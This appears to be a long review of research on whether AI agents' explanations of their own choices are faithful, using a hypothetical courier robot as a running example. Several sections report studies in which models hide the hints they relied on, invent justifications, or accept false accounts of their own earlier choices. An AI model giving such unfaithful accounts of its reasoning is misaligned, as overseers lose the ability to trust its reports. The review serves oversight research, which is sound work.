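An overseer with a simulator can run experiments on an agent as well as watch it. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses the experiments. Someone asks, for instance, why a self-driving car changed lanes. Over up to ten rounds, the language model can add or remove a vehicle, force a vehicle to act differently from a certain moment on, or check what a vehicle was doing. It drafts an explanation after each result, then writes a final one. In one scenario, a model wrote that the car had to slow down if it stayed in its lane, and that it did not change lanes if a neighbouring vehicle never merged.

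Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for how well it matched an expert's account. AXIS raised the average score of all five models. GPT-4.1 rose from 3.00 to 3.23, and o4-mini, which improved most, rose from 3.59 to 4.23. These gains are less certain than they look, because the standard errors were mostly around 0.3 and the researchers reported the AXIS draft that the same judge had scored highest, whereas a model without the simulator had only one attempt.

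Claude 3.5 also predicted the car's next action from four possibilities. It was right 53% of the time with no explanation, and between 45% and 73% of the time with one from AXIS. For three of the five models, the AXIS explanation was less useful for this prediction than the one the same model wrote without the simulator. The study used no human judges, and newer language models might choose better experiments.

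In the courier's case, AXIS could partly replace the four tests. Forcing the robot onto B at the depot would show whether it turned back to A, and removing traffic from B would show how large a lead B needed before the robot switched. Together these results would identify a tie rule or a general reluctance to switch. But AXIS has no query that changes the order in which the robot lists its routes, so it could not distinguish a hidden preference for A from a default to the first-listed option.

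The language model can also make claims that its results don't support. In the lane-change scenario, o4-mini wrote that the move "wasn't a random drift but a deliberate way to maintain speed". The simulations could show that changing lanes maintained the car's speed, but none of the available queries tests whether anything in the car's planner was deliberate. Llama 3.3 sometimes ran a query about an unrelated vehicle in the seventh round and then based its whole explanation on that result.

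### Turning a record into an answer

A detailed record is of little use until someone puts it into ordinary language, and whoever does so may add reasons that were not in the record. Jason can save an agent's entire mental state to a file at every reasoning cycle. At ten cycles a second, the courier would produce 36,000 files an hour. Those files would contain the cause of its decision at the turning, but an overseer who wanted to know why the parcel was late could not realistically find it by reading them.

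The coffee method uses fixed rules to turn factors into English. The resulting sentences are stiff, such as "I had Money", but the rules cannot add a reason that was not among the factors. For the 2026 experiment, software generated the factors and a person wrote them out in English. In two of the six scenarios, a drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, yet the full explanation includes "a task to guide the first responder". The mistake may have come from the labels in the goal tree or from the rewriting, and a reader who saw only the English could not tell which.

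Language models write more naturally, and the AgentSpeaX researchers plan to connect their explainer to ChatBDI, which uses one to translate between BDI agents and people. But a language model could turn the log entry "applicable: A, B; took A; reason: first in list" into "I took A because it was the more dependable route", which sounds better but is false. This error is easier to catch than one in a self-explanation because the text can be checked against the log. Software could require each reason in the text to cite a log entry, and a person or a second program could check that the entry supports it. This check would miss any reason the language model left out, so the overseer would also need to see the original entry.

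## How language models handle equal options and their own earlier choices

When a language model makes the decision itself, an engineer has no selection function to read. The engineer can still give the model many choices between nearly equal options, change one factor at a time and count how often it picks each option. Those counts show which factors a true explanation would have to mention, whatever reasons the model gives.

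### Names, numbers and invented cities

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied choices with no right answer. They used 200 numbers below 1,000, 200 of the most common American first names, and 199 names of invented cities. They paired the items within each set at random and had models choose from each pair, in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, which gave about 20,000 comparisons per set for each model.

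The models chose the larger of two numbers between 70% and 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. In three arbitrary rankings that the researchers drew up for comparison, the larger number ranked higher between 41% and 55% of the time. The models also tended to choose prime numbers, names that begin with a vowel, and names that were popular for babies born in 2020, and they usually rejected names that were popular in 1960.

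In the courier example, these are hidden preferences. An agent choosing between lockers 412 and 871, with no other basis for choosing, would probably take 871. If it explained, "The lockers were equal, so I picked one," it would leave out why it tends to pick 871.

Because every pair appeared in both orders, the experiment also included the third of the four tests for the courier's message, which changes the order of the options. This table gives the share of comparisons in which each model took the first option:

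| Model | Names | Numbers | Invented cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 63% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 57% | 57% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 59% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 50% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 51% | 48% | 39% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a name in 82% of its comparisons on average when the name came first and 18% when it came second. The rate stayed at 82% when the researchers lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.1, so randomness in the choice of tokens doesn't explain the effect. Position had almost no effect on the same model's choices between cities. GPT-5 Mini ignored position with names but favoured the second city. An engineer who tested either model on one kind of option could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about another, so the courier's engineer would need to test the courier on routes.

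A rate near 50% doesn't prove that position had no effect, either. A model could choose the first-listed option in half of the pairs and the second-listed option in the other half, regardless of which option was listed first, and the rate would still average 50%.

The wording of the question changed the results too. When the researchers asked "which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly answered in alphabetical or numerical order. Commands such as "Please identify your preferred option" seemed to lead to the first-listed option more often than other wordings did. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers calculated the share of answers they would have to ignore for the rest to fit a single ranking of the numbers. The share was 0.2% for "put first" and a third for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?"

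The "put first" question therefore acted as a tie-breaking rule, probably without anyone intending it. Two engineers who gave the same courier slightly different instructions could get different behaviour at the same junction, and neither courier would have a reason to mention the wording. The effect varies between models. For Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers could not distinguish it from chance, whether the options were names or numbers.

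In an appendix, Blumer and colleagues had a second language model read each chain of thought and list the factors it mentioned. For choices between names, these were often the name's sound, its cultural associations and how modern it seemed. How modern a name seemed may sometimes have been a true reason, since it fits the measured preference for recent names. But the researchers did not check whether the factors listed had influenced each choice, and the reasoning came from choices among an older list of names than the one used for the win rates.

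The appendix also cannot show how often the models considered two options equal. The researchers told the second model to leave out statements of neutrality, such as "no preference", and to count as decisive only factors that described the chosen option. If a model had reasoned "I have no preference, so I'll take the first", the list would have included only "first presented".

### Why position matters most in close choices

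The way language models choose tokens suggests why a small bias can have a large effect when options are nearly equal. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use this process to measure what models prefer. They gave twelve models menus of investments, listing each investment's expected return and standard deviation (how much the return varies). The models had to answer with a single token, such as "A" or "B".

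Before choosing a token, a model computes a score for each one, called a *logit*. If only two answers are possible, the probability of A depends on the difference between their scores, u_A and u_B, and on the temperature, τ:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/τ))

Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the score of whichever option comes first, and the temperature is 1. If two options otherwise have the same score, each is chosen 62% of the time when listed first and 38% when listed second. If one option is 4 points ahead, it is chosen 99% of the time when listed first and 97% when listed second, so the bonus matters much more when the options are tied. At a temperature of zero, the model would always choose the first option if the scores otherwise differed by less than 0.5, and the higher-scoring option if they differed by more.

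Buchanan and Foster found a pattern of this kind. The models almost always rejected an investment that was worse on both measures, and they ranked investments consistently. Changing the order of the menu could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another, but this showed in its choices only when it was nearly indifferent. One of their checks, which resembles the stocking experiment, tested whether a model was equally likely to choose either of two labels for the same investment. This was one of the two checks on which the models did worst.

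This result leaves open one possible cause of the courier's choice, a default to the first-listed route that operates only when the routes are nearly equal. Such a default would be hard to detect from the courier's explanation, because "the routes were effectively equal" would be true and would be part of the reason that list order mattered. The message would be false only in saying that the existing plan broke the tie.

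An agent that shops for someone could have the same problem when two products are similar. If two kettles had nearly the same price and ratings, a seller might gain more by moving up the list than by improving the kettle. Adding a decoy, a third option strictly worse than one of the two, might also help the seller. Buchanan and Foster's models did badly on the other check, which tested whether such an option changed the strength of preference between the first two. These are inferences from a study of investments, however, and a real shop page has pictures, reviews and advertisements that could outweigh position. An agent that reasons at length before buying may also behave differently from a model that has to answer in one token.

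### Showing or hiding the first answer

None of these choices included an option the model had already picked. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) added one by asking models the same question twice. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, which of two latitudes matched a particular city. The second time, the transcript showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. It also included advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or offer no answer.

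The fourth test deletes the record of the choice by hiding the model's first answer. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser offered no answer, Gemma never changed a visible answer. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones.

The researchers tested whether the model was just copying what it had written. They asked it the easy question of which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own, so it was still using the question. The model might also have given more weight to text in its context than to facts it had to recall. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the text, and the effect remained.

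The effect of seeing the first answer disappeared when that answer was credited to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of the visible answers and 31.3% of the hidden ones, a difference that was not significant. Another model's answer should be about as good evidence of the truth as Gemma's own, so the result suggests that Gemma was not simply treating its earlier answer as evidence.

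The difference between visible and hidden answers could still come from a tie rule or a general tendency not to switch. The question and the order of the options stayed the same, which rules out a hidden preference or a default to the first-listed option. The tendency not to switch had limits, since Gemma switched more often when the adviser was said to be more accurate.

The model's confidence is harder to reconcile with a tie rule, which would settle the choice without changing how highly the model rated each option. Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities of the two answers, and found that showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the courier worked like Gemma, choosing A would make it rate A more highly, and by the second decision it might no longer treat the routes as equal. The statement "the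 routes are effectively equal" could then be true without accurately describing how the courier rated them.

A side effect of the fourth test is that the model may follow unreliable advice. When Gemma's own answer was hidden, it followed an adviser that was right 50% of the time on two-answer questions, which is no better than guessing, more often than not unless its initial confidence had been above about 77%. Deleting the courier's record might therefore leave the courier open to any stray suggestion in the text, so the rest of the text needs to be neutral.

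These were questions of fact with one right answer, so keeping a wrong answer was a mistake. When two routes are equal, keeping to one does no harm and may save time. The models are also old by now. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same tendency as Gemma 3, but newer models may not.

A more recent study, *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), examines a related influence by placing a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own earlier turn and measuring how this shifts the odds of its answer to a different question. It does not repeat the comparison of visible and hidden answers. The earlier word and the later answer were linked in models of widely different sizes, which suggests a cause beyond the courier's four. If writing "yes" once makes a model likelier to write it again, a courier that answers "Stay on A?" with "yes" at one junction may do so at the next because of the word, not the route. Asking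 "Switch to B?" instead would help reveal this.

### How the chosen option comes to look better

In psychology, *choice-supportive bias* is people's tendency to attribute more good features to an option they chose and more bad ones to an option they rejected. Kumaran and colleagues apply the term to Gemma's increased confidence. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the bias in how models describe options. One of their measures is how much more readily a model attributes good features to the option it chose than to the one it rejected, where zero means no difference. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.32, GPT-4o 0.12, Qwen3-235B 0.07 and DeepSeek-R1 0.06.

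Changing the prompt did not reliably fix the problem. A counterfactual prompt, which asks a model to consider how things might have been otherwise, worsened DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.06 to 0.49. Further training worked better. The researchers wrote examples in which a model had to assess the same feature once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one. After training on 2,500 of these examples, all four models scored within 0.07 of zero.

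This bias would make an agent especially likely to claim falsely that the option it chose was clearly better than a nearly equal one. For example, a courier that had picked route A when route B was about as good might later describe A as more dependable and B as riskier. An overseer can guard against this by comparing the explanation with estimates that the software saved before the choice. Asking the courier to assess the routes again would not help, because the second assessment might have the same bias.

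### Starting the model on the other option

The first test starts the courier on B. With a language model, the easiest way to do this is to edit the transcript so that the model appears to have chosen B. But Gemma stuck to a visible answer only when the answer was presented as its own. If a model recognises that someone else wrote the edited text, the test may no longer measure what the engineer wants.

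Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell when text presented as their own was inserted by someone else. They collected 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and, for each model, kept only those it always answered the same way. Then they inserted text favoring the other answer. For a model that preferred indie games, one version added an earlier turn in which it appeared to have chosen blockbusters, then asked for its final answer. Other versions inserted a piece of reasoning or the opening words of the reply.

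When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether any of its text had come from elsewhere, it recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on the method. It never disowned text they had not changed. More thorough questioning raised the figure for inserted reasoning to 95%, so the lower figures are partly due to how the researchers asked.

Disowning inserted text and returning to the original preference often happened separately. When the researchers inserted an earlier turn, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer without disowning the text in 28% of trials, and disowned the text but went along with it in only 4%. When they wrote the opening of its reply, it disowned the text but went along with it in 28% of trials. Further experiments suggested that an unfamiliar style mainly affects whether a model disowns text, while a conflict with its preferences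 mainly affects whether it changes course. Engineers therefore can't assume that a model that raised no objection accepted the inserted choice as its own.

A courier that went back to A after starting on B would fail the first test. But going back is weak evidence here, because Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which the model had a stable preference, and even an agent with a tie rule should go back to an option it clearly prefers.

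The discarded questions would be more useful for the courier, because they include those where a model's answer changed with the wording, as it might when two options are nearly equal. If a model kept whatever answer the transcript contained on those questions, but went back to its own answer when its preference was stable, it would be acting much as a tie rule requires.

### Explaining a choice the model did not make

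An edited transcript misleads the model before it acts, but a mistaken overseer can also mislead it afterwards by asking it to explain something it didn't do. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* by adapting the choice-blindness experiments of Johansson and colleagues. People and language models judged which of two AI-written responses was better, a kind of judgement developers use to train models.

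Wu recruited 50 people online, and each of them compared 20 pairs. On four of the trials, the next page displayed the response they had rejected, under a heading stating that they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps. But their explanations suggest that this figure overstates how often people invented a reason:

| What the explanation referred to | Share of swaps |
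|---|---|
| The response they had really chosen, with no objection | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |
| The swap itself, as an objection | 9.0% |

Only the explanations in the second row clearly fit a choice the person had not made. Those in the first row may have been faithful, since they referred to the response the person originally preferred. Language models sorted the explanations, and Wu reports checking every classification by hand.

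Wu left each language model's first answer in the transcript and then misstated its choice, for example by writing "Great, so you preferred Response A" to a model that had chosen B. Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had rejected Response A as unhelpful and repetitive. After the false statement, it praised A as focused and clear and criticised B as confusing.

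Most models did far better than the people, but their task was easier. They could reread both responses and their own answer, while the people saw one response with no label. Wu tested how much the models relied on their written reasons by having them give only "A" or "B" the first time. Acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted it, even with only the letter as a record of their choice.

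Wu also reports that models were more likely to accept the statement when their original preference was weak. We might expect this in a near-tie, but Wu counted a preference as weak if human raters had preferred the other response. A model can disagree strongly with the raters, so the result is only indirect evidence about close choices.

A model that corrects an overseer's mistake may still give in to an overseer's opinion. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but called the other response much better and suggested that the model reconsider. The thirteen models for which this condition ran properly gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

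This experiment changes what happens after the choice, so it doesn't rule out any of the four possible causes of the courier's decision. A courier that can answer "No, I stayed on A" has read its transcript correctly, but the transcript may not contain the reason for its choice. The results do suggest that "What did you do at the junction, and why?" is a safer question than "Why did you switch to B?" because it contains no false claim. The second question could prompt some models to explain a switch that never happened.

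### A secret choice that did not exist

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a more basic way that a report of an earlier choice can be wrong. Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, and the answers varied across all ten.

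A person who said "done" would normally have an option in mind, but these models cannot have had one that differed from run to run, because a language model's state depends on the text it has processed, and that text was the same every time. If one run later produces "3" and another "7", the difference must have arisen when the software drew a token for the answer. This argument doesn't rule out a general leaning towards some options, which every run would share. Shkolnikov uses *deferred commitment* to mean the mistake of treating a later report of a choice or a reason as evidence that it already existed.

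The models reliably kept a secret choice when one existed. When the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned it about 99.9% probability when asked. If the instructions also supplied a reason, such as that the option was even-numbered, the models gave that reason. Shkolnikov also let a random draw produce a choice and left it in the transcript. The models' later answers matched that choice about 99% of the time, and their explanations justified it.

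Unlike a secret choice, the courier's choice of route is recorded in the transcript, as its command to take A, but the transcript may not contain a rule for what counts as a tie. Unless the instructions set a threshold, or the courier worked one out in its earlier reasoning, "effectively equal" may have no definite meaning until someone asks for one.

An engineer can check by asking, in many separate copies of the transcript, how large a difference the courier would have ignored. If the answers range from thirty seconds to three minutes, the courier had not settled on a threshold, and the overseer shouldn't rely on any single answer to predict its next turn. If every answer is "one minute", the overseer still needs the second test to find out whether the courier behaves that way.

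The engineer could also run several copies of the agent from the transcript as it stood just before the decision. If some copies stayed on A and others turned onto B, each could give a sensible explanation of its choice. But all of them would have had the same estimates, instructions and existing plan, so "I kept my plan" would be an incomplete explanation even from the copies that stayed.

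## Testing and training the reasons that language models state

Counting a model's choices shows what influences them, but not whether the model would mention those influences when asked. To find out, researchers need to know at least one real cause of a decision, which is simplest when they introduce it themselves, and then check whether the explanation mentions it.

### Planted hints

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues put superficial cues into prompts to steer models towards particular answers. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the models as using their chains of thought to rationalise answers that came from the cues. In the same year as Turpin's study, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. Models could sometimes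 still reach the right answer, so the written reasoning was not always what produced it.

An engineer could apply Turpin's method to the courier by listing B first and checking whether the courier ever mentions the order. To apply Lanham's method, the engineer would edit the courier's reasoning, just before it writes its command, so that B appears to be four minutes faster. If the courier still chose A, the comparison in its reasoning probably did not determine the choice. But the courier might instead have noticed the mistake, since the correct estimates would still be in its prompt.

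In April 2025, Anthropic published a version of Turpin's experiment using two *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor had indicated answer A. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Some hints were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system and giving it the answer. Claude mentioned hints of this kind 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that left a hint out was substantially longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

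In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The model learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings its written reasoning mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. The model often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic notes that the quizzes were contrived and easy enough to answer without written reasoning. A model that has to work through a hard problem in writing may have difficulty leaving out what it relies on.

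Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The rates also depend heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* cites a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If models mainly mention influences that look like problems, they might not mention list order because it looks harmless.

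Mayne and colleagues expect such tests to lose their value as models stop being misled by hints. Newer models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Equal options may keep the method useful for longer, because even a model that ignores every wrong hint needs some way to choose between them.

### Arguing for both sides of a question

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for false reasons without planting cues in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions comparing two values, such as the release dates of two films. The second question in each pair swapped the two, so exactly one answer should be "yes". They chose values that were close together and asked each question ten times.

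One pair of questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In a longer run of this example, the researchers asked each question 200 times. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model correctly said "no" 198 times. In one answer it correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly said "no" 126 times. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

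To exclude random mistakes, the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on that whole group of questions, and its errors went in the direction of the lean. GPT-4o-mini gave unfaithful answers to 13.5% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku to 7.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on only 7 pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance on 2.

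The models appear to favour one answer for certain kinds of question and then find an argument for it. Sometimes they changed the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that different wordings might instead lead a model to recall different facts. They also say that passing their test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so a rate of 0.04% does not mean that the other explanations were all true.

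This test would need changing for a real tie. If two routes take exactly the same time, "no" is the right answer both to "Is A faster than B?" and to "Is B faster than A?" The researchers removed such pairs. For the courier, an engineer could ask "Should you stay on A?" in one copy of the transcript and "Should you turn onto B?" in another. The courier can do only one, so answering "yes" to both would be a contradiction, however sensible each explanation sounded. A courier that answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second may be following a tie rule, or it may just prefer A.

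### Three results that seem to conflict

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who measured how much a model's explanation helps another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, reducing the predictors' errors by 11.0% to 36.5%.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there less than three years, while Sonnet's emphasized that her pay was low for her age and education. The related question described an employee who had worked at the company longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. The predictors guessed each model's answer to the related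 question correctly when given that model's explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

Self-explanations were usually less distinctive than that example suggests. When the researchers replaced an explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the share of errors removed fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For example, GPT-5 models' own explanations removed 35.9% of errors, while other models' explanations of the same answers removed 31.7%. Self-explanations therefore narrowly pass the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people, which is to be more accurate than an outsider's guess.

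Explanations also raised the predictors' accuracy less when the model's stated confidence was low (4.5 percentage points) than when it was high (11.9 points). Low stated confidence was rare, and unstable answers are hard to predict with or without an explanation. Still, explanations may also help less in near-ties, where we would expect a model's confidence to be lowest.

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Szeider asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the model had to describe its current state and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In some runs, the model also had a tool described as clearing built-up strain and resetting the model to a neutral state. In others, it had a tool for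 checking the system's status. Both tools only returned a message.

A faithful report on the task should not change when only the surrounding language changes. Yet after the models used the reset tool, their strain ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible. Ratings fell less after the models used the status tool, by 0 to 0.57 points depending on the model. Further runs showed that the reset tool's description was enough to cause the drop. Szeider then told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress. Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings after a reset, while Opus stopped using the tool.

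Szeider acknowledges that the description may have changed something inside the models, as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. The ratings might then have been accurate reports of the models' state, but they would still have been a poor guide to the task. An overseer could run a similar check on the courier by giving it a tool that is described as able to "recalibrate route estimates" but that leaves the estimates unchanged. If the courier is more inclined to call the routes equal after using the tool, its judgement depends on more than the estimates.

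Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested models' explanations of why they did not choose an option. Small open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions by choosing from short profiles of people or films. Rastogi asked each model which option it had ruled out and what that option's profile lacked, then added the missing fact and asked the question again in a new conversation. For example, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a false sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film.

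Any new sentence might draw attention to an option, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Rastogi then added each sentence to the profile of an option that the model had not mentioned. The counts below include only cases in which exactly one of the two edits led the model to choose the edited option.

| Edits compared | Only the first edit worked | Only the second edit worked | Significant after correction for multiple tests |
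|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, added to the rejected option (three models, four options) | 25 | 7 | Yes |
| The same, with three other models | 10 | 6 | No |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, added to an unmentioned option (original three models, four options) | 17 | 6 | No |
| Irrelevant sentence, added to the rejected option or to an unmentioned one (original three models, six options) | 36 | 9 | Yes |

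The odds ratio in the first row, 25/7 or 3.57, suggests that the stated reason had some influence, but it rests on 32 of about 380 cases. In the rest, the two sentences had the same effect. Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect the effect in the third row. If the missing fact really mattered to a model's choice, supplying it should help any option that lacked it, but this effect was not significant after correction. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence had more effect on the option the model had named than on one it had not. The named option was probably the runner-up, so a small change could more easily put it ahead.

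Another reason for caution is that the relevant and irrelevant sentences differed in how naturally they fitted the profile, and the first result weakened when Rastogi compared only the closest matches. In addition, about 32% of the models' specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

These studies can all be right because they test different properties of explanations. Mayne and colleagues test whether explanations help on average, so an explanation can score well and still leave most of the errors in place. Szeider tests whether something irrelevant can change a report, and a report can be informative while being easy to influence. In Szeider's runs with the status tool, strain ratings rose by 0.75 to 2.78 points from the early actions to the late ones, as rejections accumulated. The ratings followed the task to some extent, but a misleading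 description could still shift them.

The studies also cover different kinds of statement. In Mayne and colleagues' study, models explained how they used facts in the question. In Szeider's, they rated their own condition, and in Rastogi's, they stated what an option lacked. Model size may also account for some of the difference, since Mayne and colleagues found that the smallest models gave the most misleading explanations. Their results suggest that a capable courier's explanation would help an overseer predict how it weighs time against crowds. They give much less reason to trust its explanation for choosing between tied routes, since the facts about the routes do not settle that choice.

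An engineer could adapt Rastogi's method to the courier's message, which implies that B lacks a large enough lead. The engineer would supply that lead by making B much faster, which is the second of the four tests. Rastogi's results suggest that the control for that test should also change what the courier reads about B, for example by noting that the council has repainted the street signs on B. If the courier switches about as often after that change, the size of the lead did not cause the switches.

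### Whether these tests suit language models

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations, because language models violate the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind such tests. Two of their objections are that a model's answers vary between runs and can change after trivial edits. The same problems complicated the four tests for the courier.

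Their remaining objection is to tests that delete the words an explanation cites. A language model can fall back on what it learned in training, so it may still judge a review positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling. Edited text can also sound unnatural and cause a model to refuse, or contain patterns that the model exploits instead of the reasons under test.

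The first two objections seem to call for improving the experiments, not replacing them. Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question repeatedly and found that GPT-4o-mini's rate of unfaithful pairs stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at three temperatures. Rastogi used irrelevant sentences to measure how much any edit would disturb the choice. The objection to deleting words is stronger, but Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note that an unchanged answer can count against an explanation. If a model says it relied on certain words but gives the same answer without them, those words were at least not necessary.

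Their criticism applies least to the approach of Mayne and colleagues, who deleted nothing and took their related questions mostly from real records. The objection about varying answers still applies, because Mayne and colleagues took only one answer to each question. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss prediction tests, because they consider these tests to be derived from the ideas of faithfulness and plausibility.

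### Training on preferences that researchers chose

Ordinary training already affects how faithful a model's explanations are. Mayne and colleagues examined saved versions of Olmo 3, an open model, and found that its explanations became more useful for predicting its behaviour during the later stages of training, when developers turn a general text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems by rewarding right answers, expecting it to rely more on its written reasoning and so mention hints more often. The rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

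Training directly for accurate explanations is harder, because the trainer needs to know the true reasons. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) solved this by choosing the reasons. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of decision, such as Macbeth, who was buying a flat. Each decision depended on five attributes, which for Macbeth included floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

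The researchers then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The examples included the two options and the choice, but never the weights. When the trained models made new choices for the characters, the weights that best explained these choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. The models had learned the preferences, so the researchers could check whether the models could also report them.

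The researchers asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighting each attribute, so the models could not look back at their choices and work out the answer. Their reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they were actually using. Without the training, the correlations on the same questions were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result.

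Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that the two sets of numbers have in common, and it rose from between 25% and 29% to about 55%. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. This matters more for practical use, because nobody deliberately chooses most of a model's preferences.

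The researchers do not claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose as Macbeth does may also have taught the models to describe his tastes, without the choices and descriptions being connected when the models choose. This might not matter to an overseer as long as the descriptions stay accurate, but if later training changed the choices and not the descriptions, the overseer would have no warning.

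The method also does not cover how the courier chooses between nearly equal options, which is the hardest part of its decision to explain. Each character took the option with the higher weighted total, however small the difference, so the models had no tie rule to learn or report. A courier trained this way might accurately report how it weighs speed and crowds but still give a false account of how it makes such close choices.

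### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

In July 2026, Cheah and colleagues trained models to report influences that a trainer can detect without having chosen the model's preferences. They inserted a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question and checked whether this changed the model's answer. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer, and for not mentioning it otherwise.

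They worked with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Before training, there was almost no correlation between what the models mentioned and what had influenced them. After training with inserted words, the score on their measure, the phi-CCT, was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. With inserted opinions, the reported scores were 0.66 and 0.61, but these two are less certain because the paper gives the same numbers, to three decimal places, for a different experiment.

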